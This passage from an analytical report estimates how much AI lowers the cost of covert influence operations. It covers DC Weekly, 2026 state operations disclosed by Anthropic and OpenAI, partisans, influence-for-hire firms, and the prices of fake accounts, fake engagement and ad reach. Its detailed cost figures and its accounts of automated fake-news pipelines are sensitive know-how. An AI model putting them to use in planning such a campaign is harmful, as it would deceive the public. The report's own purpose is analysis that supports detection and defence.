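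The leaks contain more about reporting than about pay, so payment by volume is partly inferred from what contractors count. Two of the three main functions of a Chinese commenting system that Ohlberg examined are monitoring staff and evaluating their performance. China's online commentators are known as the "50-Cent Party" after an alleged fee per post, although their pay varies widely. In Russia, Cyber Front Z set its staff a quota of comments.

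There is good evidence that contractors exaggerate. Peruchon and Layan found that the Company's staff praised their own exploits, took credit for what others had done and left out their failures. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's October case, discussed below, Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors and claimed credit for events they had not caused. China-linked accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also had ChatGPT write and polish their work reports. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help editing status reports on covert operations.

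AI therefore makes both the activity and the paperwork about it cheaper. Human review is nearly the whole cost of a short AI post, and a contractor paid by the comment also gains by skipping it, because the client counts the comments without reading them. That may help explain why some operations in Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* relied on mass-produced, low-quality posts that drew minimal engagement.

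Events outside the operator's control are better evidence of reach. Before Namibia's 2024 election, the Company circulated a forged British letter about secret funding for the opposition. The Company's own staff estimated that the story reached 1.7 million people, so that figure should be heavily discounted. The official denial that followed is much easier to verify.

### One website before and after it adopted AI

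Only one study has followed a real state operation as it adopted AI. *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined DC Weekly, a Russian-run website that posed as an American news outlet. The site existed mainly to make a small number of invented stories look credible. It helped spread more than a dozen, including a claim, repeated by members of the US Congress, that Ukraine's President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

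The routine articles around those stories made the site look like a newspaper. Until September 2023 the operators copied them word for word, mainly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the name of the source. On 20 September they stopped copying and began publishing rewritten stories from Fox News and Russian state media, keeping the facts, quotations and pictures. One article published that day included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others contained leftover notes about the slant the operators wanted, such as a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. The operators also had AI score source articles for importance, probably to help choose which to use.

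Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. They used the busier period as the baseline because output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, which would have exaggerated the increase. A regression discontinuity analysis, which tests for a jump at a cut-off date, confirmed that output rose. That test gives most weight to the weeks around the switch, which include the slowdown, so 2.4 is the more cautious estimate.

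On a fixed budget, publishing 2.4 times as many articles requires the cost per article to fall by 58%. Cheaper writing can't explain that, because the operators had been copying articles for almost nothing. They may have saved time on choosing and formatting stories, or spent more money. There was also more news to rewrite after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. Wack and colleagues did not know the site's costs, could not rule out other changes inside the operation, and had no similar site without AI for comparison.

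AI helped DC Weekly's operators more by adding variety and slant to their articles than by saving them money. At $15 each, 22,889 original articles from human writers would have cost about $343,000. AI was cheap by comparison, but DC Weekly had never paid that price. An analyst who multiplies an operation's AI output by the price of human writing will count savings on work the operation would never have bought.

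**Variety.** To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues used a statistical model that splits each article among 28 topics, and then calculated the entropy of each split:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the article devoted to topic *i*. An article on a single topic scores 0, and one divided equally between two topics scores 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The paper calls this almost double, but it is about 1.5 times. Entropy also rose with every other number of topics they tried, from 4 to 48.

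The result is an average of individual articles' scores, so it shows that the average article mixed more topics, but it doesn't directly show that the site covered more of them. A site that published equal numbers of pure crime stories and pure sports stories would score 0. The wider set of sources is better evidence of the site's range.

They also compared the articles' topics in June and October, using a language model to score how well a topic label fitted each article. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, and fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news. The increases for guns and crime remained after they controlled for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. The operators may have wanted this mix, or it may have come with the new sources. Wack and colleagues accept that it could have been accidental.

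**Persuasion.** In a survey, 880 American adults each read one of twenty articles about the war in Ukraine, ten published before the switch and ten after. They rated their agreement with the article's main claim and the credibility of the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the level among people who had not read them. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers rated the site about equally credible in both periods (a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, p = 0.513).

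Finding no difference doesn't prove that there is none, and 20 articles on one war are a small sample. Still, the comparison was demanding, because the copied articles came from established outlets that specialize in partisan writing. The survey didn't measure how many people would have come across the articles on their own. Publishing 2.4 times as much background material also doesn't make a site's few invented stories 2.4 times as influential.

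Cheap background material is more useful when somebody exposes a site, because AI then cuts the distribution cost of replacing it. After the BBC and Clemson University identified DC Weekly as part of a Russian operation in December 2023, the operators quickly set up several similar sites. Each needed a stock of plausible articles, and AI could supply them in new words.

### The state operations that AI companies caught in 2026

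Anthropic and OpenAI have since published several cases of states or their contractors using AI. These are good evidence of how some operators use AI, but not of how many do. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they are not typical. Each company also sees only what operators do with its own models. GoLaxy, for example, can run DeepSeek's open model on its own computers, where no AI company would notice.

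The table includes two operations that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The ratings use the Breakout Scale.

| Operation | What AI did | How far it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Russian state-media desks (Anthropic) | Drafted articles, translations, captions and voiceover scripts | From a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to material aired on RT |
| Radio station in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Wrote scripts, staff contracts and job descriptions; scored staff articles | Category Four |
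| Three Iranian state institutions (Anthropic) | Wrote doctrine manuals, personas, plans and multilingual posts | Category Three |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates (Anthropic) | Wrote reports, UN testimony and files on critics | Category Three |
| International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank promoted from Russia (OpenAI) | Wrote social media posts and replies; made logos | Low Category Three |
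| "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America (OpenAI) | Wrote internal reports, fake leaked documents and audio scripts | Category Five |
| "Bogus Bylines", an Iranian operation (OpenAI) | Polished articles and pitches; wrote comments and reports | Category Four |

The Russian state-media desks had the least trouble finding an audience. One user was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, whose articles appeared on that outlet's Telegram channel and on the news agency RIA Novosti. Another wrote in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik, and a third prepared on-screen text for RT's broadcasts. Anthropic estimates that Claude helped them produce what would normally take a full editorial team, but it could not tell what share of the outlets' material came from them.

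These outlets have already paid for their transmitters, websites and followers, so generation makes up nearly all the cost of an extra article. Cheaper text therefore helps them much more than the operation's total budget suggests. Airtime and readers' attention then become the limit. A broadcaster that has filled its schedule can use further savings only to cut staff or add languages and regions.

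The clearest example of cutting staff comes from surveillance. According to Anthropic, a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. In the influence cases, operators more often used AI to expand. One of the Iranian institutions worked in six languages and planned to reach 20.

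AI could save very little on writers at Radio Lengo Songo, the Central African station. The Company set aside nearly $100,000 for its work in the country in May 2024, part of it to run the station. Ten journalists on Yalike's usual salary would have cost less than $1,500 a month, or 1.5% of that sum. Claude instead helped one Russian-speaking coordinator supervise a local newsroom. The coordinator used it to write contracts requiring loyalty to Russia and the country's president, grade staff articles on political criteria and recommend whom to dismiss. The operation also got its material onto the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists.

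The campaign linked to the United Arab Emirates also needed people and money for work outside the AI chat. One user with a private AI system wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, but Anthropic could not confirm whether it reached its audience. The operation also funded a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts. One Iranian institution had dozens of activists repackage the security services' material and paid for promotion on more than 100 channels.

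The Burke Institute filled its website with other people's articles, much as DC Weekly had before it adopted AI. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The site listed well-known academics as its experts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the site named at least three current or former Council experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. The operation used ChatGPT to generate promotional material, which typically got few views, although its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

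"Dark Clark" got much further with less generated content. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that this was the first time OpenAI had disclosed operations it considered high-impact. The Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to write reports that discussed wage scales, hiring and dismissals. The centre's local employees apparently did not know who they worked for. They produced much of its research themselves (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*), so AI did not remove the cost of employing them.

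The Category Five rating rests on a deception about schools. Posing as an education authority in Peru, the operators said they had persuaded some schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A local outlet reported one such event. After a Polish news report, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry. The deception depended more on a false identity and an old quarrel than on the volume of content. In Bolivia, a fake recording about water cuts in La Paz drew an official denial. AI may have made that forgery itself cheaper to produce.

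OpenAI found possible links between "Dark Clark" and Politology, also known as the Company, which Anthropic connects to the radio station, but did not attribute the operation to any agency. If the link is right, the Company's 2024 budget is a reasonable guide to what "Dark Clark" spent money on, and content generation was a small part of that budget.

### When AI replaces a paid placement

OpenAI found that campaigns aimed at established media reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. The Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines" may have found a way to get into established media without paying. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and write to editors. About a dozen outlets published almost 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026, roughly six a month.

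At the top prices the Company paid in Benin and Argentina, 100 placements would have cost between $60,000 and $250,000. Fluent English could therefore save an operation far more on distribution than on writing. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, one of the DC Weekly researchers, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to get such articles published.

The saving is probably much smaller than those sums. Some outlets might have accepted the articles for free, and one persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post. The state's role is also uncertain, because OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm hired to run a campaign. One outlet has nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but not all of them would have read a planted article.

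Editors can also make this method more expensive. Middle East Monitor, a British site that published at least 21 of the articles, has taken down the fake authors' pages. If outlets start to verify new contributors, operators will need real people willing to sign the articles, and the Company's accounts suggest what such people charge.

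## Estimate the gain for partisans and for firms that sell influence

Many partisans work for free, so their limit is time rather than money. The fixed-budget rule still works if the analyst counts hours instead of dollars. Suppose a volunteer gives a cause ten hours a week, eight for writing posts and two for putting them online. If AI cuts the writing time per post by 78%, as in the earlier example, the volunteer can publish about 2.7 times as many posts in the same ten hours.

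### What one person can produce

The Bangladeshi operator who wrote in favour of the Awami League gained more from AI than that, because software did nearly all the work. According to Anthropic, a script asked Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 requests for an image generator. The known output is at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image requests, or about 100 batches. Other software turned the material into audio and video and queued it for YouTube.

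If it takes an hour to invent a story, two minutes to write a headline and ten minutes to find a suitable picture, the same output would take 600 hours by hand, or 15 working weeks. If each batch used 6,000 tokens, the text would cost $0.30 at GPT-6 Luna's price and $30 at GPT-6 Astra's. The money saved looks small, though, because 600 hours are worth about $3,300 at Musser's midpoint wage, and rural Bangladeshi pay is probably lower. Even on the lowest estimate, the Russian network known as the Company could save eight times as much in a month.

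The gain to this operator is better described as being able to start at all. Few people would spend 15 weeks inventing news for free, but many more might spend a few evenings on a script. The operator wanted to reach rural Awami League supporters with limited literacy, and wrote privately that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no sign of a wide audience, and even if the plan had worked, most viewers would already have supported the party.

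Large movements probably gain less than lone operators. A party with 5,000 volunteers already has plenty of people to write posts, and each volunteer brings a personal account and friends who trust them. AI can write posts for a small movement but can't supply those friends, so it narrows the gap in output between big and small movements much more than the gap in reach.

Some partisans use AI to hold conversations rather than to produce more content. Anthropic banned accounts that it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile. The operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his or her style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. A person can hold only a few such conversations at once, so nearly all the cost is labour, and AI removes most of it. Anthropic rated the operation Category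 Two on the Breakout Scale, though the scale is a poor fit for private conversations.

This operation also relied less on volunteers than the Bangladeshi one. At least four people involved worked for the movement's official media, a committee approved the content, and operators repeatedly used the phrase "per our contract". If the movement pays its staff, AI saves it money as well as time.

### When platforms pay partisans

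*Meta Caught Paying Nazis to Post on Facebook* (Landymore, 2026) reports on an investigation by Australia's ABC News, which found that Hugo Lennon, a white nationalist with ties to neo-Nazi groups, had been receiving payments through Facebook's Content Monetisation programme since September 2025. The page of The Noticer, a white supremacist site that X had banned, joined the programme in November 2025. *Meta Has Paid Far Right Accounts for Their Posts* (Pisoni, 2026) describes accounts in the programme that promote white supremacy and neo-Nazi ideas in the United States. *Funding LGBTQ Hate* (Ellerton, 2026) counts at least 29 high-reach accounts with a history of anti-LGBTQ rhetoric.

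Nobody outside Meta knows how much these accounts earned. Facebook paid nearly $3 billion to 16 million accounts in 2025, an average of less than $190 each. That is too little to pay a salary, but it would cover a year of AI images for a page that publishes ten a day. Accounts with large followings must earn far more than the average. Media Matters' *Pro-Hitler and Holocaust denier account* reports that a pro-Hitler account on X with more than 99,000 followers said it had received $3,000.

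Proving that an account is enrolled in one of Meta's programmes is easier than proving it was paid. Meta publishes lists of enrolled accounts, which the non-profit What To Fix archives. According to What To Fix (2025), when reporters asked Meta about an earlier study of these lists, the company answered that being listed did not prove an account had received money. The reports cover what these accounts post, not how they make it, so they are evidence about partisans' income but reveal little about their use of AI.

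Payment blurs the line between partisans and content farms, and a small change to the break-even rule shows how. A partisan with access to platform payments publishes a post when

*v* + *Er* / 1,000 > *c*,

where *v* is what spreading the message is worth to the partisan, *E* is the expected number of views, *r* is the payout rate and *c* is the cost of the post. For a content farm, *v* is zero. Take a post that costs $0.10 and should get 100 views at $0.50 per thousand. It will earn $0.05, so a farm won't make it. A partisan will, as long as spreading the message is worth more than $0.05. Partisans therefore keep posting on subjects that farms have abandoned, and they are less sensitive to changes in payout rates.

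An analyst can't observe *v* directly but can watch whether an account drops a subject that stops making money. *Why Meta is paying for controversial content* (Cinque, 2026) describes "meme factories" in Indonesia, India and China that post in support of One Nation, an Australian right-wing party, without really knowing who its leader is. These factories would presumably drop One Nation for a better-paying subject, but Lennon, whom police removed from a Melbourne hotel for shouting racial abuse at India's prime minister, probably would not.

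Political parties have joined the programme too, although Meta's rules exclude them. What To Fix's *How Facebook Monetizes Political Parties* (2025) found dozens of party pages that Meta had approved over six years. One belonged to the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, a main target of the Bangladeshi operator's invented stories. That page has 3.9 million followers and had been in and out of Meta's payment schemes since 2021. Another belonged to La Libertad Avanza, Argentina's governing party, and Meta removed it from the list in October 2025. What To Fix found no wrongdoing by the parties and blamed Meta's enforcement.

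### Campaigns that use AI openly

A campaign that broadcasts an AI-made advertisement under its own name differs from the Bangladeshi operator, even if the advertisement misleads people. *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an ad by a group called Make Oklahoma Great Again that shows Mike Mazzei, a Republican candidate for governor, embracing an AI-made Hillary Clinton. The ad does not mention AI, but viewers can find out who is behind it. Mazzei can therefore answer the group, complain to broadcasters or sue, whereas a target of the invented Bangladeshi stories had nobody to sue.

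The estimate should therefore leave such ads out of the covert total, and cheaper generation hardly changes their cost anyway. Thirty seconds of Google's most expensive video costs $12, so ten attempts cost $120, while the Oklahoma group spent more than $200,000 on airtime. Wilkins reports over 220 AI-made ads in the 2026 midterm elections and $137 million spent on showing them, or about $620,000 an ad. He puts this at nearly a quarter of all midterm advertising, but that share is probably much too high because it divides an October total by a March figure from Wesleyan University researchers that covers only House and Senate races.

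Campaigns cross into covert manipulation when they hide who is paying. In October 2026 NewsGuard invented a consulting firm and offered 60 political influencers up to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate if they kept the payment secret. Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026) reports that 21 were interested and five declined. A narrated AI slideshow of the same length costs about $0.77, so nearly all of the $2,000 would buy access to the influencer's followers and their trust.

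### What influence firms charge

An influence-for-hire firm's prices show how much of its service is content. The best price list from before generative AI comes from *The Price of Influence*, by the security company Recorded Future. The company invented a business and hired two vendors from Russian-language criminal forums, one to praise it and the other to attack it. Both did the job in under a month. One charged $45 for a short article, while the other charged $15 for an article and $8 for a social media post. Prices for placing an article in a publication ranged from $100 to an advertised $49,440 for the Financial Times, though a listed price doesn't prove that the vendor could deliver.

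The favourable campaign cost $1,850, of which writing its two articles accounts for $90, or 5%, at the list price. The hostile one cost $4,200. Three articles and 100 social media posts would come to $845, or 20%, and less with fewer posts. If these vendors are typical, writing that cost nothing would have cut the price of a campaign by at most a fifth.

Prices at the top of the market are much higher and harder to compare:

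| Year | Seller | What the money was for | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Two vendors on criminal forums | One campaign for an invented company and one against it | $1,850 and $4,200 |
| 2021–22 | Metric Media, a US network of sites that resemble local newspapers | Websites, text messages, printing, postage and other services for political groups | $14 million |
| 2022 | "Team Jorge", run by Tal Hanan | Manipulating an election for an African politician | About €6 million (quoted to an undercover reporter) |
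| 2024 | Stoic, an Israeli political marketing firm | Hundreds of fake American accounts and at least five websites | About $2 million |
| 2026 | Clock Tower X, an American firm | Pro-Israel articles, text messages and advertising | $9 million paid by April |

The Metric Media total comes from the Columbia Journalism Review, and the Team Jorge quote comes from D+C, a development magazine. Hanan denied any wrongdoing, according to OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*. Ynetnews' *Israel runs covert influence campaign targeting US lawmakers, report* and Michigan Public both cite the New York Times's finding that Israel's Diaspora Ministry hired Stoic, but the ministry denied it.

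Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports the payments to Clock Tower X, the firm of former Trump adviser Brad Parscale. The OECD's AI-written summary, *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives* (2026), puts the whole contract at $46.5 million and reports that the firm published hundreds of articles to influence how chatbots answer questions about the war. Parscale's work is closer to lobbying than Stoic's was, because the client and the fees are public.

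The table shows that firms still charged high fees after AI made text cheap. It doesn't show whether AI raised or lowered prices, because no two rows cover the same service. At $15 each, 500 articles written by people would cost $7,500, less than 0.1% of what Israel had paid Clock Tower X by April. Clients paying this much are buying contacts, advertising and somebody to take responsibility for the work.

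### Who keeps the saving

A small cost saving can raise profit by a large percentage. Suppose a vendor sells the $4,200 campaign and spends $3,000 on it, including $600 on writing. If AI cuts the writing bill by 78%, or $468, profit rises 39%, from $1,200 to $1,668. If the vendor's other costs were $900 higher, the same saving would more than double profit, from $300 to $768. Firms with thin margins therefore have the most to gain from AI relative to their profits, as long as they can hold their prices.

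If rivals force the vendor to pass on the whole saving, the price falls by 11%, to $3,732. That would attract some new clients, but probably not a new class of client, because price was not what kept most small businesses away from these services. Fortune (2019) had already described Recorded Future's total bill of $6,050 as affordable for restaurants and shops.

AI can do more for firms by making new services possible. LKM Company, the French agency behind about 70 fabricated news sites, published at least 8,913 articles, or about 127 a site. At $15 an article, human writers would have cost about $134,000. AI drafts that a person checks would cost about $5,400, and unchecked drafts about $5. As with DC Weekly, LKM would probably not have paid for human writers, so the $134,000 overstates its saving.

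LKM's model could also rewrite one news story in opposite political directions for different audiences, so a firm with clients on several sides could serve all of them from one source article. Anthropic thinks one or more clients may have had an interest in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but it could not identify them. Of the articles, 318 (3.6%) dealt with Congo. The rest may have served other clients or made the sites look like newspapers. Cheap text helps with both uses, but most of the articles drew little visible engagement.

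An Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, used AI mainly to build software. Its platform for Malaysian politics combined census and voter data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies with more than 1,000 fake accounts on X, a fake news site and invented dossiers on an opposition politician. It was marketed as a "military-grade" system for political operations. Building such a product is the expensive part, and a firm pays for that only once.

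In an invented example, a platform costs $120,000 to build and $5,000 to run for each client. A firm with three clients has to charge each one $45,000 to break even. If AI cuts the building cost to $30,000, the firm can break even by charging three clients $15,000 each or a single client $35,000. Small firms can then enter a market that used to need several customers at once. Anthropic's account of BBS fits this pattern, since Anthropic found no evidence that BBS won the contract it sought with Malaysia's communications regulator.

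### Do these firms gain most?

Influence firms may gain because they seek money, as content farms do, while working for political ends, as states and partisans do. They can charge clients for content that advertising revenue would never cover, and they can spread the cost of AI tools over many clients. Anthropic lists influence sold as a service first among the trends it observed. In two of its nine influence cases, an ordinary advertising or marketing business ran the operation alongside its other work.

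However, adding the gains from the two motives counts the same money twice. If AI saves $468 on a campaign, either the firm keeps it as profit or the client pays less. Any political effect belongs to the client, often a state or a party. An analyst who has already credited Israel with what Stoic did, or Russia with its contractors' savings, can't also credit the firms. The firms' own gain is their profit, which is likely to rise most in the early years, before competitors cut their prices.

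Their measured reach is poor. Anthropic put BBS in Category Two, like LKM, and the Kenyan operator, who wrote posts in batches of 50, in Category One. Early bans partly explain this. Stoic did get its campaign running, but the New York Times called it "sloppy" and ineffective, according to the news agency JNS. Some posts didn't match the supposed identities of the accounts that published them.

Low reach harms the client more than the firm, at least until the client notices. Private clients can be as easy to impress with activity as governments are. BBS's dashboard showed the likes and views its fake accounts produced, and one request was for a million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister's account. Israel recently renewed its contract with Parscale's firm, although the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of Israel had risen from 53% to 60% in a year. Israel may believe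 that opinion would otherwise be worse, and it can't easily measure whether that is true.

Clients could also do the work themselves, as the Bangladeshi operator did. Gouliev (2026), in *Disinformation-as-a-Service*, found engagement, amplification and targeting sold separately on more than 25 ordinary online marketplaces and 15 on the dark web. Researchers at the NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, ran a test campaign of sponsored posts on five platforms for €252. A client who needs only text and a little advertising has less and less reason to pay an intermediary.

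Firms can still sell things that AI can't produce, such as access to outlets and influencers. An industry insider told Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, about outlets that would publish whatever he wanted for a few hundred euros. According to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a marketing company called Urban Legend has probably arranged payments to more than 80 influencers on X for over a year, and most of their posts carry no disclosure.

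The other is deniability. EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, compares the arrangement to hiring mercenaries, because the client gets the results without the blame. A government that does the work itself saves the fee but loses that protection. Cheaper AI should therefore push firms from selling content to selling contacts and deniability, which cost about as much as before.

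Exposure threatens that part of the business. Anthropic traced LKM's 70 sites to a single operator account through their shared infrastructure and published the firm's name. Clients who paid for secrecy lose it, and an agency with ordinary customers has to explain itself to them. If the agency faces a 5% chance each year of an exposure that would cost it $200,000 in legitimate business, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. With AI saving it $468 a campaign, the agency would have to sell 22 campaigns a year to cover that loss.

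## Price distribution: accounts, reach and removal

An influence firm can lose clients if it is exposed, but most operators also face the everyday costs of distribution. Although fake accounts are very cheap, the expense of reaching real readers limits what anyone can do with cheap content.

### What a fake account costs

Most platforms text a code to anyone who opens an account. Sellers with large stocks of phone numbers charge a fee to receive that code for a customer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index of these fees, the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

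The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average fees for verifying an account in the year to July 2025. Verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, which the researchers attribute to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. It cost $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. High prices in a country don't protect it much, because most readers wouldn't notice that a Facebook account posting about American politics was registered in Russia.

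Telegram and WhatsApp are different because other users can see which country a number comes from. An account verification cost an average of $0.89 on Telegram and $1.02 on WhatsApp. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, while the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They suspect influence operations caused the increases, although prices don't show who was buying.

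The researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts and succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. If both sellers charged the average US price, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first and $0.29 from the second.

Buyers can also get ready-made accounts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), written for NATO StratCom COE, compares their prices. The researchers also bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for their own posts, identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered them, and checked how much the platforms removed. The table combines their results with the Cambridge fees.

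| Platform | One verification | One finished account | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $0.08 | €0.086 | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | $0.10 | €0.008 | 22% | 84% |
| X | $0.10 | €0.013 | 82% | 43% |
| TikTok | $0.11 | €0.072 | 4% | 68% or 83% (the study gives both) |
| YouTube | – | €0.067 | 55% | 56% |
| VKontakte (Russia) | – | €0.715 | 96% | 70% |
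| Bluesky | – | €0.116 | 55% | 100% |

An Instagram account can sell for less than a cent, which is less than the fee for verifying one, so the two markets probably sell different things. Either way, verification costs little. At $0.10 each, the 1,000 fake X accounts behind the Malaysian election platform would cost about $100 to verify, and LKM's 320 or so about $32. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes 575,000 mostly dormant Facebook accounts, created mainly in Pakistan and probably stored so they would look older when scammers used them. Verifying all of them at $0.08 each would cost $46,000.

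### What readers cost

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues spent €252 on a test campaign, including €130 on advertisements that received 206,234 views and 200 likes. The advertisements cost €0.63 (roughly $0.70) per thousand views and got about one like per thousand.

The next table applies that rate to an operator who buys every view. As in the earlier estimates, a post costs $0.44 if a person writes it and $0.10 if AI drafts it and a person checks it.

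| Views bought for each post | Total cost, human writer | Total cost, AI draft | Posts for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.51 | $0.17 | 3 times as many |
| 1,000 | $1.14 | $0.80 | 1.4 times |
| 10,000 | $7.44 | $7.10 | 1.05 times |

AI therefore helps most when an operator wants many different posts, each seen by a few people, but it does almost nothing for an operator who pays to show a single story to a whole country. An election campaign that needs voters from one place would probably pay more than $0.70, so it would gain even less.

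Fake views are cheaper but don't come from real people. In the StratCom test, €10 could buy 156,000 of them on X, or about €0.06 per thousand. Operators buy them to make a post look popular, hoping that people will trust it or that the platform's ranking system will show it to real users. The researchers also paid €121 for 17,442 fake comments, or 0.7 cents each, so operators can already buy comments for very little without running a language model.

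Meta's figures for networks it removed show what some operators spend on advertising. In the table, a person who followed a network on both Facebook and Instagram counts twice.

| Network | Spent on ads | Followers | Spending per follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers in France and Spain, probably working for Russians, aimed at France and Africa | $21,400 | 189,600 | $0.11 |
| Russian network aimed at Hungary's election | $1,400 | 15,200 | $0.09 |
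| Russian network aimed at Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | $27,600 | 64,600 | $0.43 |
| International Burke Institute, the fake think tank | $6,400 | 400 | $16 |

These prices are rough because some followers may be fake and others may have arrived without seeing an ad. But the Burke Institute, which used AI-made analysts with matching photos and videos, still had only about 400 followers.

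Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, is an even clearer example of a campaign that produces a lot of content but reaches few people. It runs large numbers of ads that pair an image with a few words, and it builds no audience. Meta says its automated systems usually block the ads before anyone sees them. Meta has an interest in praising its own defences, but if it is right, free image generation would gain Doppelganger almost no readers on Facebook.

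### What removal adds to the cost

In its report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) says it acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimates that fakes made up 4% of daily active people in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth. Meta also told the UK Parliament that its systems found 99.9% of the fourth-quarter accounts before any user reported them. That percentage covers only the accounts Meta caught, so it doesn't show how many Meta missed. In the StratCom test, which is a better guide to missed accounts, Facebook had removed only 39% of the fake accounts after five weeks.

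Other platforms' own figures are hard to compare. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues checked, X's latest report covered 2024, Meta gave no equivalent number for Instagram, and YouTube and Bluesky published only partial annual counts. In the researchers' tests, the average removal rate rose from 13% in 2024 to 50% in 2025. Part of that rise comes from VKontakte's 96% removal rate, and Bluesky was new to the test.

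Removing an account doesn't always undo its work. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts, yet 70% of the engagement stayed online.

Suppose an account costs *A* to set up and publishes *N* posts before the platform removes it. If each post costs *g* to make, the full cost of a post is

*g* + *A*/*N*.

For a throwaway account, *A* is about $0.10. That adds one cent per post over ten posts, or five cents if the platform removes the account after two. An account with an audience is much more expensive to lose. At $0.11 a follower, an account with 1,000 followers costs $110 to build. That adds $1.10 per post over 100 posts. If the platform removes the account after 20 posts, it adds $5.50 per post, or 55 times the price of the AI-drafted post.

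Faster removal has little effect on spammers but badly hurts anyone who has spent money building an audience. Cheaper text doesn't reduce that loss, because they spent the money on followers.

### How each actor reaches people

Anthropic found that most of the influence content it uncovered in 2026 drew little or no authentic engagement, partly because of its early bans. The widest authentic reach came through state media, including FM, satellite and shortwave radio, and global television.

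| Actor | Main route | What extra reach costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content farm | Recommendation systems | Nothing, if a post succeeds | The platform can stop showing its posts |
| State | Its own broadcasters and outlets | Little, once it has paid for them | Limited airtime; sanctions and blocks |
| Influence firm | Bought or automated accounts | Cents per account | Few real readers |
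| Partisan | Groups and friends who already agree | The volunteer's time | Hard to reach anybody else |

Recommendation systems can give farms an audience that would be expensive to buy. The ghost creators got 45 million YouTube views for free, which would have cost about €28,000 in advertising at StratCom's rate. Cheap generation suits this route better than any other, because an unsuccessful post costs only what it took to produce.

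**States.** The Russian state-media desks could distribute an extra story for almost nothing, but a newcomer can't build a broadcaster with a language model. Having a transmitter doesn't guarantee wide reach either. The exiled Iranian opposition movement in Anthropic's report uses television, satellite and shortwave radio, yet Anthropic put its operation in Category Two.

**Firms.** Meta describes an influence-for-hire network run from Israel, with 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Clusters of automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments under the network's main posts so that the platform would show those posts to more people. The Instagram accounts had about 248,000 followers, and the network spent only around $100 on ads. The network's own accounts could make up only a small fraction of those followers, but it could have bought others, and Meta does not say how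 many were real.

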